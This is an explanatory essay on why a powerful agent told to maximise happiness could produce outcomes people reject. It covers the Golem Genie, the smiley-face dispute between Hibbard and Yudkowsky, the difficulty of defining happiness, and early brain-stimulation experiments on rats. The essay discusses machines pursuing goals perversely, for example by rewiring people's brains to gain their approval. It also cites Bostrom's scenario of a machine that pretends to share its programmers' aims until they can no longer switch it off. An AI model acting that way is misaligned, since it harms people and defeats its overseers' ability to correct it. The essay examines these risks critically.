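# Why maximising happiness goes wrong when technology can alter minds and bodies

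## What is the problem with telling a powerful agent to maximise happiness?

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that results in the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Jeremy Bentham gave the view its modern form in England in the 1780s, and John Stuart Mill popularised its name in the nineteenth century. Both thought that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, a position called hedonism, so people often sum up utilitarianism as "the greatest happiness".

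Bentham wrote largely about legislation, and he expected governments to use punishment and reward. Trying to maximise happiness with these tools mostly leads to reforms that many non-utilitarians would also welcome. Difficulties appear when the agent has much stronger tools. If it could switch on pleasure inside a brain, rewrite what people want, or manufacture new minds, the option with the most happiness would look nothing like a Benthamite reform. Moral philosophers have long used imaginary cases of this kind as objections to maximising happiness. Writers on artificial intelligence later used them to ask what a very capable machine would do if told to maximise happiness.

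### The rule as a sum

Utilitarianism combines three claims. The first is that outcomes decide what is right, so breaking a promise is wrong only because of its consequences. The second is that only welfare makes an outcome good or bad, so equality, beauty and knowledge count only insofar as they make someone's life go better. The third is that welfare adds up across individuals, with a given amount worth the same whoever has it. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Chappell co-wrote, lists this equal weighting as a separate element, impartiality, but it can equally well be treated as part of the third claim.

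Adding up happiness across people implies that preventing enough mild headaches would be better than saving a life. Many people find that hard to accept, though the textbook points out that most of us tolerate speed limits high enough to kill some people because lower ones would inconvenience a great many drivers.

Written out, the total rule scores an outcome like this:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the welfare of one individual over a whole life (negative if the life contains more bad than good), and n is the number of individuals who ever live. An agent can raise W in two ways. It can increase some of the w's, or it can increase n by adding individuals whose w is above zero. The formula doesn't specify what w measures, and whether "happiness" has a definition precise enough to use for w is a separate, difficult question.

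Many utilitarians now prefer to grade acts from better to worse instead of calling everything short of the maximum wrong. That makes the view less demanding for human beings, but it leaves the ranking of outcomes exactly as it was, and the ranking is all that an optimiser needs. (An optimiser is any agent, human or machine, that searches for the option with the highest score on its goal.)

### What ordinary life holds fixed

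A government that wants happier citizens has to improve their circumstances, such as their food, safety, health, and perhaps their chances of finding company and decent work. Apart from drugs such as alcohol and opium, there is no way to change much how much pleasure people's brains get from those circumstances. People's desires are also fairly stable, since upbringing and advertising change them slowly. Population changes over generations, and every new person needs years of feeding and care. As long as these limits hold, raising total happiness is nearly the same as improving lives in ways that people recognise as improvements.

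Technology can loosen each of these constraints, though it has got further with some than with others. Electrical stimulation of the brain can already adjust pleasure, if crudely. *Can You Overdose on Happiness*, in Nautilus, describes a patient with electrodes in his brain whose neurologist, Matthis Synofzik, turned up the voltage step by step. The man broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high. At 5 volts it was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose sharply, so they settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked for a higher setting, to be a little happier, and Synofzik refused. This is only one patient, and the stimulation had side effects, but it made him happier without changing anything else in his circumstances.

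Changing what people want is more speculative. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite neuroscientists who locate human desire in the brain's dopamine system. If that is roughly right, an agent able to rewire the system could satisfy people by changing their desires, and might find this easier than giving them what they already want.

If computer programs can have welfare, which nobody has established, a powerful agent could change the number of beings that have it. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that exact copying is one of the most basic features of software and takes little time or effort once the hardware exists. A population of digital minds could therefore grow about as fast as someone could build computers.

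### A thousand people

Suppose a thousand people live on an island. Their welfare averages 6 on a scale where 10 is the best possible life and 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. An agent can leave them alone or make one of three changes.

| Option | People | Average welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Better health care | 1,000 | 7 | 7,000 |
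| Implants that fix everyone at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Replace the islanders with 5,000 others | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |

The total rule ranks the options in that order, from worst to best. Hardly anyone would dispute that health care is better than doing nothing. People disagree about the implants, and few would call the replacement an improvement, since all the original islanders are gone and the newcomers are worse off than the islanders were. But the formula for W has no term for who the individuals are, so replacing the islanders does not in itself lower W.

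The table leaves out the islanders' terror at being replaced, which the rule does count. Suppose the terror lowers every islander's score by ten points. That takes 10,000 off the replacement's total and leaves 15,000, still well above the total for the implants. Scoring by the average instead of the total would put the replacement last, but it would put the implants first.

The example also has no natural stopping point. Say that the agent controls a quantity R of resources, and that each individual costs c to keep alive and enjoys welfare w. Then it can support R/c individuals, and the total is

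W = R × (w / c)

R is fixed, so the best outcome is the one with the highest w/c, or welfare per unit of resources. If all four options on the island use the same total resources, each newcomer uses a fifth as much as an islander. If an islander uses 1 unit, a newcomer produces 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 units of welfare per unit of resources, while an islander with an implant produces 10.

Human beings need housing and eight hours' sleep, so they are very unlikely to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources of anything that can feel. Raising that ratio leads towards what some writers call hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Trading the quality of lives for a greater number of them leads towards Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

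Utilitarians in real life don't behave like the agent on the island. Almost all of them treat maximising happiness as a standard for judging acts, but advise people to follow ordinary moral rules from day to day, such as not lying or killing, because working out consequences case by case is slow and people get it wrong. This is good advice for humans because of our limits, so an agent that calculates far better than we do has correspondingly less reason to follow it.

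### The Golem Genie

The worry about giving a goal to a powerful servant is older than the current discussion of AI. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, expected that people would one day stop writing programs line by line and simply describe their intentions to very capable software. He warned that the more methods we let a servant choose from, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that we may not discover a misunderstanding until it is too late to turn back. His examples were old tales of wishes gone wrong, such as the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw.

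He also thought we deceive ourselves when we say that we know what we want and just can't express it clearly. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," he wrote, and suggested that a sensible first wish to a genie would be to ask what we want most.

Muehlhauser and Helm, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with dangers from advanced AI, used the genie to test moral theories. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years, when someone must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent theory that anyone states. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories carries out orders exactly, with results its master never intended.

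The genie is dangerous because it has what Muehlhauser and Helm call *superpower* and *literalness*. Superpower means that it can reshape the world by methods so efficient that no human would have expected them. Literalness means that it recognises only precisely specified rules and values, with no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm predict that such a genie, if given hedonistic utilitarianism, will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. This is the w/c calculation from the island taken to its extreme.

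What the machine would do depends on how "pleasure" is defined. One account in neuroscience treats pleasure as a kind of gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations. A machine with that definition could add the gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that all of it goes to the sensation of lying still on the ground. If the definition covers anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and have each set its own signal to the maximum. Telling the machine to minimise human suffering instead doesn't help much, because the surest way to do that is to kill everyone painlessly.

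Muehlhauser and Helm extend the objection beyond utilitarianism to other moral theories. They note that moral rules conflict, and that someone who holds rigidly to a promise to meet a friend for lunch will walk past the victim of a car crash. They claim that philosophers have so far found repugnant implications in every consistent theory, and that a being which enforced any of these theories everywhere would make those implications real.

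Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the agent would follow the instruction literally. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from a remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that this scenario is incoherent. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning is fallible, since its concepts are imprecise and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that the drip was not what they meant, it would have excellent evidence that something had gone wrong. To carry on, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they aren't. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) says that he came to think this point was important after lengthy discussion.

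The usual reply comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls such outcomes "perverse instantiation", meaning that a goal is met as stated but in a way that defeats the purpose of the people who stated it. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for a reading group on his book *Superintelligence*, explains that the machine may know what its programmers meant but still not act on it, because its goal is, for example, to make people smile, rather than to do what the programmers meant.

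This seems right as an answer to the charge of incoherence, since people quite often understand what someone meant and do something else. But this answer doesn't show that anyone would build such a machine, or keep it running after it started behaving oddly. The philosopher John Danaher raises that doubt in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggesting that developers would probably abandon a system that followed its rules in bizarre ways.

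Literalness matters less to the ethical question than the dispute suggests. Loosemore's objection concerns a machine that misconstrues what people asked for, but nobody on the island misconstrues anything. A thoughtful human utilitarian who understood the total rule exactly and could choose any row of the table would face the same ranking, so superpower is enough to produce the problem without literalness.

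### The argument in four steps

Without the folklore, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A rule of the form "maximise total happiness" selects, from all the states an agent could bring about, the one with the highest score.
2. If the agent can set pleasure, wants and numbers directly, that state lies far outside familiar human life.
3. Most people reject that state when they hear it described.
4. So either the rule leaves out something we value, or the rejection is a mistake.

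Step 1 only states what "maximise" means. Whether step 2 is true depends on what happiness is and on what brains and computers can do. A hedonist who thinks the greatest pleasures need a rich and varied life could dispute it.

Step 3 is a claim about what people think. Muehlhauser and Helm support it by citing "our intuitive negative reaction" to worlds of maximised pleasure, but they offer no survey of who shares that reaction. They conclude from it that pleasure is not the only thing we value, which is the first half of step 4. The second half of that step deserves more attention than they give it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. Someone who recoils from a universe of tiny blissful minds may be noticing a real loss, or may be unable to imagine what it is like to be such a mind.

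A reader might also ask why any of this should count against a rule that works well in every case anyone has actually met. Engineers keep using a formula even if it fails at temperatures no machine will reach, but philosophers tend to reject a rule over a single counterexample, however outlandish. Danaher, in his IEET commentary, asks whether that standard is reasonable here. He sketches the argument that a sufficiently powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world, so the outlandish cases would be among its real options, but he leaves the question open. The danger depends largely on how much power the agent has. A health minister deciding where to build clinics can add up welfare without much danger, because she can't install the implants or replace the population.

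## Can "happiness" be defined precisely enough to serve as a goal?

The health minister can manage without a definition of happiness. When she opens a clinic, patients have less pain, report more satisfaction with their lives and are in better moods, and some go back to work and start seeing friends again. People call all of these happiness, and they usually rise together, so she never has to decide which one she is aiming for. An agent that can raise each one separately needs to know what the w in the formula for total welfare measures.

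### What people mean by the word

The narrowest meaning of happiness is pleasure, the felt enjoyment that Bentham had in mind. A pleasure happens at a particular time and has a duration and an intensity, so it lends itself to adding up. On this view, a happy life has a lot of pleasure and little pain, whatever the person thinks of that life.

Survey researchers usually ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10. The answer is a judgement, and it can differ from how the person feels. A polar explorer may be satisfied with his life even while he is in pain from frostbite, and a man who lives in comfort may be dissatisfied because he thinks he has wasted his talents. The answer can also depend on whom people compare themselves with, or on whether they think it ungrateful to complain.

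The philosopher Daniel Haybron, who has emphasised that weakness, identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, which includes moods, deeper emotions and the tendency to have them. The pleasure of eating a biscuit doesn't count, because it leaves that condition unchanged. Someone who is happy in Haybron's sense takes small setbacks lightly, so his happiness today depends partly on how he would feel if his train were late. The patient with electrodes in his brain illustrates how happiness in this sense can differ from pleasure. At 5 volts he felt fantastic and very anxious, so he may have had more pleasure than at 3 volts, but his emotional condition was arguably worse.

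"Happiness" is also the traditional translation of Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, which means a life that goes well as a human life. Such a life includes things like friendship, understanding and worthwhile activity, and people can be wrong about whether they have one. In this sense, "happiness" means nearly the same as "welfare", so anyone who uses the word this way still has to say what welfare consists in.

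The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished happiness as people live it from happiness as they remember it, a distinction that applies to each of these meanings. In an experiment he and three colleagues published in 1993, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for sixty seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt, but less. When the volunteers chose which trial to repeat, about two-thirds picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and some extra. People seem to judge a past episode mostly by its worst moment and its end, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. An agent meant to reduce pain as lived should therefore pick the short trial for them, while one meant to reduce pain as remembered should pick the long one.

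The differences between definitions of happiness matter little when only half a minute of cold water is at stake, but they get larger when an agent looks for the easiest way to maximise happiness under one of those definitions.

| If "happiness" means | Cheapest state with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Pleasure as lived | The simplest mind that can feel, under constant stimulation of whatever produces pleasure |
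| Satisfaction with one's life | A fixed conviction that life is going perfectly, whatever it is like |
| A settled emotional condition | A serenity that nothing can disturb, including the death of one's children |
| Happiness as remembered | A false memory of a wonderful past |
| A flourishing life | The least expensive life that has every item on the list, repeated without variation |

Flourishing is the hardest of these to fake, because its ingredients include things outside the person's mind. A man whose supposed friends are all paid actors doesn't have friends. But whoever lists the ingredients has to think of everything that matters in advance. If the list includes friendship and achievement but not variety, the agent has no reason to supply variety. Philosophers have been drawing up such lists for more than two thousand years without agreeing on one.

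### A unit and a zero

Even if everyone agreed on what happiness means, adding up people's happiness would require a common unit and a zero point, and measurements don't reliably provide either. With a common unit, a step from 3 to 4 in one person's life is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9 in another's. The zero point is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

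Adding up people's happiness requires a common unit, and their own ratings may not provide one. If Anna says 7 and Ben says 6, we know only that each has picked a point on a private scale. Even if both use the scale in the same way, the numbers may give only an order, as race positions do, where the gap between first and second could be a second or a minute. Suppose one policy would leave Anna and Ben both at 6, and another would leave Anna at 3 and Ben at 8. The totals are 12 and 11, so the first policy looks better. But if the steps near the top of the scale are larger than those near the bottom, the true amounts might be the squares of the answers. Squaring doesn't change who is happier than whom, but the totals become 36 + 36 = 72 and 9 + 64 = 73, so the second policy looks better. The answers alone don't show whether to square them.

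The zero point matters as soon as options differ in how many people they contain. The table of the thousand islanders took it for granted that 0 meant a neutral life. On many surveys 0 means the worst possible life, and the neutral level lies somewhere above it, at a point we can call z. If the islanders' scores came from such a survey, the totals would be:

Leave things as they are: 1,000 × (6 − z)

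Implants: 1,000 × (10 − z)

Replacement: 5,000 × (5 − z)

If z is 0, replacing the islanders gives by far the highest total, as before. If z is above 3.75, giving them implants produces a higher total than replacing them. If z is above 4.75, even leaving them alone does. So whether getting rid of a thousand people is best under the total rule can depend on where a neutral life falls on a survey scale. Surveys seldom include a question about this, and it isn't clear that people could answer one.

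A happiness scale that stops at 10 also cannot represent a pleasure far beyond anything the respondent has known. Someone who received an implant that produced such pleasure might answer 10, or might decide that her earlier tens should have been fours.

Survey answers still carry some information. People who give their job or marriage a low score, for example, are more likely to leave it later. A government comparing two clinics in similar towns can reasonably use these scores, since the population is the same under both plans and the distortions probably are too. The scores become an unreliable guide when the options differ greatly in how many minds exist or what kinds, and a powerful agent adds such options.

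### Writing the definition in code

A programmer who wanted a machine to pursue happiness would have to answer these questions precisely enough to write the answers in code. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer trying to write a function that assigns a number to every possible world in proportion to the happiness it contains. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Defining it using other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human nature, only postpones the task, because the language has no terms for those either. The definition must ultimately use terms the language does contain, such as mathematical operations and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom adds that the same problem arises for goals such as justice, freedom or ecological balance.

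A dictionary can define happiness in a line because its readers already know thousands of other words and have been happy themselves. The machine in Bostrom's example has neither that vocabulary nor that experience. He makes a good argument against definitions written by hand, but it also applies to cats. Nobody has defined "cat" in terms of memory registers, yet computers recognise cats in photographs very well because they learned from examples.

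In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark raises a problem that would remain even if the programmer succeeded in defining happiness. A goal for the whole future lacks the limits of chess, where everyone knows what winning is and the game ends. Tegmark imagines a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Once it has a complete scientific understanding of human beings, it finds that there are no souls, so its goal refers to nothing. He suspects that a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life could fail in the same way.

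Tegmark argues that evolution gave people preferences, and that words such as "delicious", "beautiful" and "happy" grew up around those preferences and suited the situations our ancestors were in. A goal for the universe would have to rank every possible arrangement of its particles. There are more than a googolplex of these (1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and the vast majority contain no people, planets or stars. Some quantities can be defined exactly for every arrangement, such as entropy or the share of all matter in the form of *E. coli*, but Tegmark knows of no final goal that is both definable in this way and desirable.

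The example of souls may be too pessimistic about happiness. People do feel things, so a completed science is unlikely to find that the word refers to nothing. "Jade" seems a better comparison, because chemists found in the nineteenth century that people had been using the name for two different minerals. "Happiness" might also turn out to cover several different things, and there are already some hints of this in the neuroscience of pleasure. The machine would then have several candidate goals, and no way to tell from its original instruction which one to pursue.

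An inexact term can be useful when most cases are clear. Barbers can use the word "bald", which has no exact boundary, because they meet mostly clear cases and have no reason to look for unclear ones. But an optimiser maximising happiness compares everything it could bring about, so it will often have to rank states that the word "happiness" was never meant to describe.

### Teaching by example

Since happiness is so hard to define, the obvious alternative is to show a machine examples of it and let the machine work out the rest. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed this in 2001. He thought rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots were hopelessly ambiguous, and that it would be better to give machines the right motives than to restrain them. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces,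 voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more intelligent ones as their emotional values, so that they were rewarded by human happiness and punished by human unhappiness. Hibbard described this motive as unconditional love for all humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the plan as an example of what not to do. In a draft book chapter that he circulated in 2006, he asked whether a powerful machine built this way would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. His 2008 essay *Magical Categories* sets out the argument behind this question at length.

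A picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high, in which each pixel is either black or white, has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. If any way of sorting all of them into "smile" and "not a smile" counts as a possible concept of a smile, there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts. Each labelled example settles the answer for one picture, which rules out half of the remaining concepts. A million examples halve the number a million times, but what remains is still unimaginably large. The remaining concepts all agree about the labelled pictures but disagree about the others.

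In Yudkowsky's illustration, trainers give a machine three smiles marked as positive examples, and some frowns and cats, a boat and a car marked as negative ones. Years later the machine, now vastly more capable, comes across a molecular smiley face. The training examples are consistent with both a concept that includes the molecular face and one that excludes it. The machine's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations to others, determines which concept it has learned.

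Yudkowsky thinks that knowing what we want the machine to do makes it seem obvious that the molecular face isn't a smile. Someone sorting works of art, by contrast, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

He also gives an example that doesn't involve smiles, which I think bears more directly on the future of happiness. It is the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal battle.

 

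A machine could learn to tell life from death using pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, but it could not work out from them whether switching off life support for a patient with a ruined brain would be killing. Nobody in ancient Greece breathed for years with a ruined brain, so the people labelling the pictures would never have drawn on the considerations that such a patient's case raises. Technology that can create new kinds of mind will produce many more such cases.

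Yudkowsky adds a story in which the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal connections) to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back, but no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky says the story may not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions that contradict one another. In some, the network detects the time of day from the shadows; in one that Minsky told, it detects a difference in how the film was developed. The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. It is best taken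 as a parable, though the essay accepts that the fault it describes does occur in real systems.

The counting argument is weaker than it seems. It would equally show that no child can learn what a dog is, since countless concepts fit the dogs any child has met. Children learn the concept because their inductive biases resemble those of the adults who taught them the word. The important question is whether a machine's biases would resemble ours in situations unlike any in its training, and we can't answer it by counting concepts.

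### Hibbard's answers

Hibbard (2006) thought the scenario absurd. He replied in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a machine that recognised human expressions more accurately than people do. Molecular smiley faces, he argued, would certainly not fool such a machine. He also complained that he had never proposed using the kind of neural network described in the tank story.

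Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, said that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake about the tanks. It would look foolish only to people who knew what the programmers had wanted. There is no separate machine to read the code, notice the error and hand it back, because "The AI *is* the code". The programmers also can't mark molecular faces as wrong while the machine is too weak to make them. Once it can, their frowns are far outweighed by the enormous number of smiles it is producing.

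Over the following days, Yudkowsky pointed out that a program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing them pixel by pixel, but that this doesn't ensure it will classify them as people would. Hibbard accepted this wording as an improvement on his own, but denied that it left much of a problem. He said that people agree on most classifications, and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

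That condition is the core of Hibbard's revised proposal, published in 2004. The machine would have two continuous learning processes instead of a fixed ability to recognise happiness. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would earn reward when humans agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would earn reward for happiness as the first currently recognised it. Hibbard had come to think this safer than hard-wiring because people and their expressions will change, especially if they start to alter their own bodies. By 2006 he had repudiated the hard-wired version, though he still wasn't sure that it must end badly.

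Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two plans. The machine would also have to learn from examples what counts as human agreement. It might make molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" instead of molecular smiley faces. In the 2008 essay, he imagines the machine mass-producing things that, by its standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

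The revision is probably an improvement while people can still correct the machine, since they can object to errors that its first trainers didn't foresee. One weakness is that Hibbard's design takes corrections from whichever beings the machine currently recognises as human, and the process that receives those corrections also decides who those beings are. If the machine ever counted smiling dolls as people, the dolls' approval would confirm the mistake.

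In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) specifies that by happiness he means expressions of long-term life satisfaction, since people who chase immediate pleasure tend not to find happiness. The machine would give heavy weight to rewards far in the future so that it didn't indulge people now and leave them miserable later. Robin Lee Powell, a member of one mailing list, objected that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that hardly anyone would recognise a person in that state as satisfied with life, and that we recognise satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation.

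This answer is reasonable, but it describes something other than satisfaction with life. Satisfaction is a person's own judgement of their life, and Powell had pointed out that a machine could switch on "satisfaction centers" just as well. Hibbard describes a flourishing life, as other people recognise it. In two steps he has moved from happy faces to something close to Aristotle's idea of happiness. He is fairly open about this, since he told Powell that his paper discusses the difference psychologists draw between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being, and the second is named after Aristotle's word "eudaimonia".

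Hibbard's requirements for a fair test of the idea include choices that a machine could not learn from any collection of smiling faces. The machine should treat the dead as having the lowest possible happiness, so that it has no incentive to kill unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness by averaging, or in some other way that gives it no incentive to change the number of people. And it should weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Each requirement may be sensible, but Hibbard chose these answers to the questions about units and zero points himself.

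### Real smiles

Yudkowsky argues that a machine built to produce smiles could go wrong even if it learned to identify them exactly as we do. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. A powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The fault would then lie in the goal, since a smile is only a proxy for happiness, measured in its place because the two usually go together.

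Danaher's commentary for the IEET goes through a series of Bostrom's examples. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles in a beaming expression. If the programmers anticipate this and forbid direct interference with the muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the programmers instead tell it to make people happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

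Those three cases are less alike than they look. Paralysed people aren't happy in any of the senses in the table, so the machine has clearly failed to make them happy. The people with electrodes may be happy in Bentham's sense. A hedonist who objects to the electrodes has to say either that they wouldn't produce the greatest pleasure or that hedonism is wrong, and better recognition of happiness wouldn't help him decide which.

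### Would an intelligent machine misread the word?

Loosemore sides with Hibbard and extends his charge of incoherence from the dopamine drip to the smiley faces. He also suggests that part of the machine's program could compare its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains first.

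Whether Loosemore or Yudkowsky is right depends on how the programmers write the check. If the machine must have their approval before it does anything, Loosemore is right, because it would also need their approval to rewire them. But a machine instructed to get as much approval as possible could rewire them to approve, so in that case Yudkowsky is right. The first check still relies on concepts such as "approve" and "programmer", but those seem much easier to convey than "happiness".

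Loosemore thinks his opponents go wrong because they imagine only machines that reason with explicit statements and work from a written goal. He prefers a design in which very many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single statement would then control what the machine does, and context would always affect its behaviour. He says that nobody has built a logical machine with close to general human ability, while about seven billion human minds already work in the way he prefers.

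Loosemore's forecast has held up rather well, since today's most capable systems are neural networks, and no programmer wrote their goals as logical statements. It is less reassuring about safety, because humans have the architecture Loosemore recommends, and some of them still pursue a single aim even when it ruins everything else and everyone who knows them objects.

His main argument has a gap as well. A machine that knows it is fallible has reason to doubt its conclusions, such as that electrodes will produce pleasure. But its goal isn't one of its conclusions, so, as Bostrom replied, it can learn what the programmers meant without adopting their aim. Tegmark gives a human example, though he uses it to argue that a machine might abandon the goal we gave it. Evolution produced sexual desire because desire led to offspring. People have understood this since Darwin and still use contraceptives,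 which nobody considers a logical contradiction.

Bostrom goes further in a passage that the IEET commentary quotes. A machine that understood what its programmers meant but didn't share their aim could use that knowledge to pretend to care about the aim until it was too strong for them to switch off. Danaher observes that assumptions like this considerably limit what we can claim to know. If good behaviour may always be pretence, watching a machine behave well can never show whether it shares its programmers' aim.

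### What language models add

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing, no machine could produce a sensible comment on either side's examples. Current language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are trained on huge quantities of human writing and will readily produce an explanation of why a galaxy of molecular smiley faces isn't what anybody means by human happiness.

Psychologists have compared such models with people more systematically. Dillion and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, gave GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, 464 short moral scenarios and found that its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found differences when they put moral dilemmas to several models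 and to a representative sample of Americans. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

These findings support Hibbard on whether a machine can learn our categories, at least for familiar situations. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating boundaries that no training data could fully specify. Much of that communication has turned out to be easier than he suggested. The findings are barely relevant to the other half of the dispute, which is about what a machine pursues. Even if a model predicts that people would hate the electrodes, a system that uses its predictions can still install them.

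If the halves were joined by making the model's predictions the goal, the machine would pursue whatever the model predicts people would call happiness. It would therefore seek the states the model rates most highly, and the model may be wrong about some of them. People also don't always have settled verdicts for the model to learn. The scenarios in these experiments were of kinds that people already know how to think about, but people disagree about the islanders' implants, and a model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would reproduce that disagreement.

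## What happens when pleasure is produced by acting on the brain directly?

The islanders' implants are imaginary, but since the 1950s scientists have implanted electrodes that animals will work to switch on, and they have put similar ones into a small number of people. Early experiments seemed to show that these electrodes produce enormous pleasure, but later research on pleasure in the brain has made that much less certain.

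### Fifteen rats and a lever

James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, discovered the effect by accident while looking for the parts of a rat's brain that control sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he let a rat wander in the open and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second pulses of current into its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had felt the last pulse.

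In the formal experiment, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) gave rats a lever that sent current into their own brains. According to SimpleStudy's student revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, there were fifteen rats, with electrodes in different parts of the brain and stimulation at 0.5 to 5 volts. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. Olds and Milner counted the thirty-second intervals in which the rat responded at least once.

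| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies near the middle of the brain, and rats with electrodes there kept pressing the lever until the current stopped. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed a fair amount when the lever delivered no current but never when it did, so they were presumably avoiding the current. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the table shows at best roughly how the effect varies across the brain.

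Olds and Milner called a brain site rewarding if an animal would stimulate itself there "frequently and regularly for long periods of time if permitted to do so" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*). This defines reward by the animal's behaviour and leaves open what the animal feels.

The percentages don't show how fast the rats pressed, since a rat that pressed twice a minute could score 100%. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives the rates. A rat that got nothing for pressing pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with an electrode at the front of the brain pressed about 200 times an hour. Those with one in the rear of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger, thirst and sex, often pressed around 5,000 times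 an hour. The highest rate, in part of the midbrain, was 7,000 an hour, or nearly two presses a second.

Olds considered whether the rats had no interest in the current and pressed the pedal out of some compulsion caused by being shut in a small box. To test this, he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, but only 12 seconds by the fourth. They had received no current yet that day, so they evidently remembered it from earlier days and were running to get it.

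Olds also tested how much pain rats would endure for the stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified floor to get three more at another. Olds increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the brain current than rats that had gone without food for 24 hours did for a meal.

### Rats that ignored their food

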